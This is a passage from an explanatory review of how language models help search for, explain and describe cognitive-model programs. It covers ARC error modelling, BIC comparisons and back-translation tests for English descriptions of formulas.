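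Scoring programs on held-out games doesn't solve this problem, because researchers may have developed the published model on the same recordings. Kwon and colleagues' experiments with different starting points are more informative, and show that knowledge of the literature can either help or hinder the search. In the planning task, starting from a standard model gave a better (lower) BIC than starting from an almost empty program (221 against 241). In the other two tasks, the almost empty program gave the better BIC (71 against 74 for learning, and 52 against 56 for memory).

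A program that the language model recalls may be right, but the best evidence that a search has found something new is a surprising prediction that turns out to be correct. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents DataDIVER, a method that searches for short programs, and confirms some of the programs' new predictions by reanalysing existing data.

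### Explaining single mistakes

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) start from a program that solves the task correctly and look for changes that would explain a wrong answer. They use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A language model receives the correct program and one person's wrong answer, and suggests changes to a few lines. The researchers run each edited program and keep only those that produce exactly that answer.

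This worked for 49% of 7,402 wrong answers. On the training puzzles, an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes explained about 26%, roughly half as many as the language model did. The method also deletes lines that no longer affect the result, so an empty function like ROTE's would disappear.

The edited programs were shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people simplify the rules. Since deleting lines can only shorten a program, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers as a control. On the training puzzles, programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for the control. This is good evidence that the method alone does not explain the simplification.

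It is much less clear that any single program is the rule a person had in mind. A median of two different programs reproduced each wrong answer. People had seen the puzzle's examples and presumably wanted a rule that fitted them, yet about 77% of the explained answers correspond to programs that fail on every example. Some people may have had the right rule but carried out only part of it, in which case the program describes the result of a slip rather than a belief about the puzzle. LeGris and colleagues say that their programs don't describe how people arrived at a rule, and suggest recording people as they think aloud.

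### Turning the code into English, and back

Language models can also translate a formula or program into English, replacing a hand-written predicate dictionary. They can simplify a double negative or leave out a redundant test, which a dictionary can't do. But a dictionary makes the same mistake every time, so researchers can find and correct it, whereas a language model may make a different mistake in every description.

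Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the main ideas in each program, then searched the lists for phrases such as "Q-learning". Gemini saw the code with its variable names, so misleading names could have led it to list mechanisms that the code doesn't implement, and counting phrases can't reveal such errors.

ROTE partly tests whether English keeps the necessary information. In one version, a language model describes the agent's behaviour in words and then writes programs from the description. With scripted agents, this was about as accurate as writing the programs directly (52% against 48%). In the household, adding the description lowered accuracy from 54% to 16%, probably because it left out details about the objects. In one description, the model called a patrolling agent's behaviour "essentially random exploration". It also wrote that the agent avoided walls and, a few lines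 later, that the agent showed no sign of avoiding them.

A stricter test of an English description is to translate it back. One model turns a formula into English, and another, which sees only the English and the list of predicates, writes a new formula. A program then compares the two formulas, which for ten predicates means checking only 1,024 combinations of truth values. No general procedure can decide whether two Python programs always behave the same way, so for code the comparison has to use a sample of situations.

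This test would have revealed the missing step in Human-Interpret's results table. The sample also needs to include slips, such as an extra click after a 48, because the leaves-first formula and its English instruction differ only in those cases.

Back-translation can miss misleading descriptions when both models share a convention that the reader doesn't know. A model with Human-Interpret's dictionary in its prompt would translate "click on unobserved roots" back into the right formula, even though "roots" would mislead a reader who knows graph theory. A description that spelled out the formula symbol by symbol would also pass, however hard it was for a person to follow.
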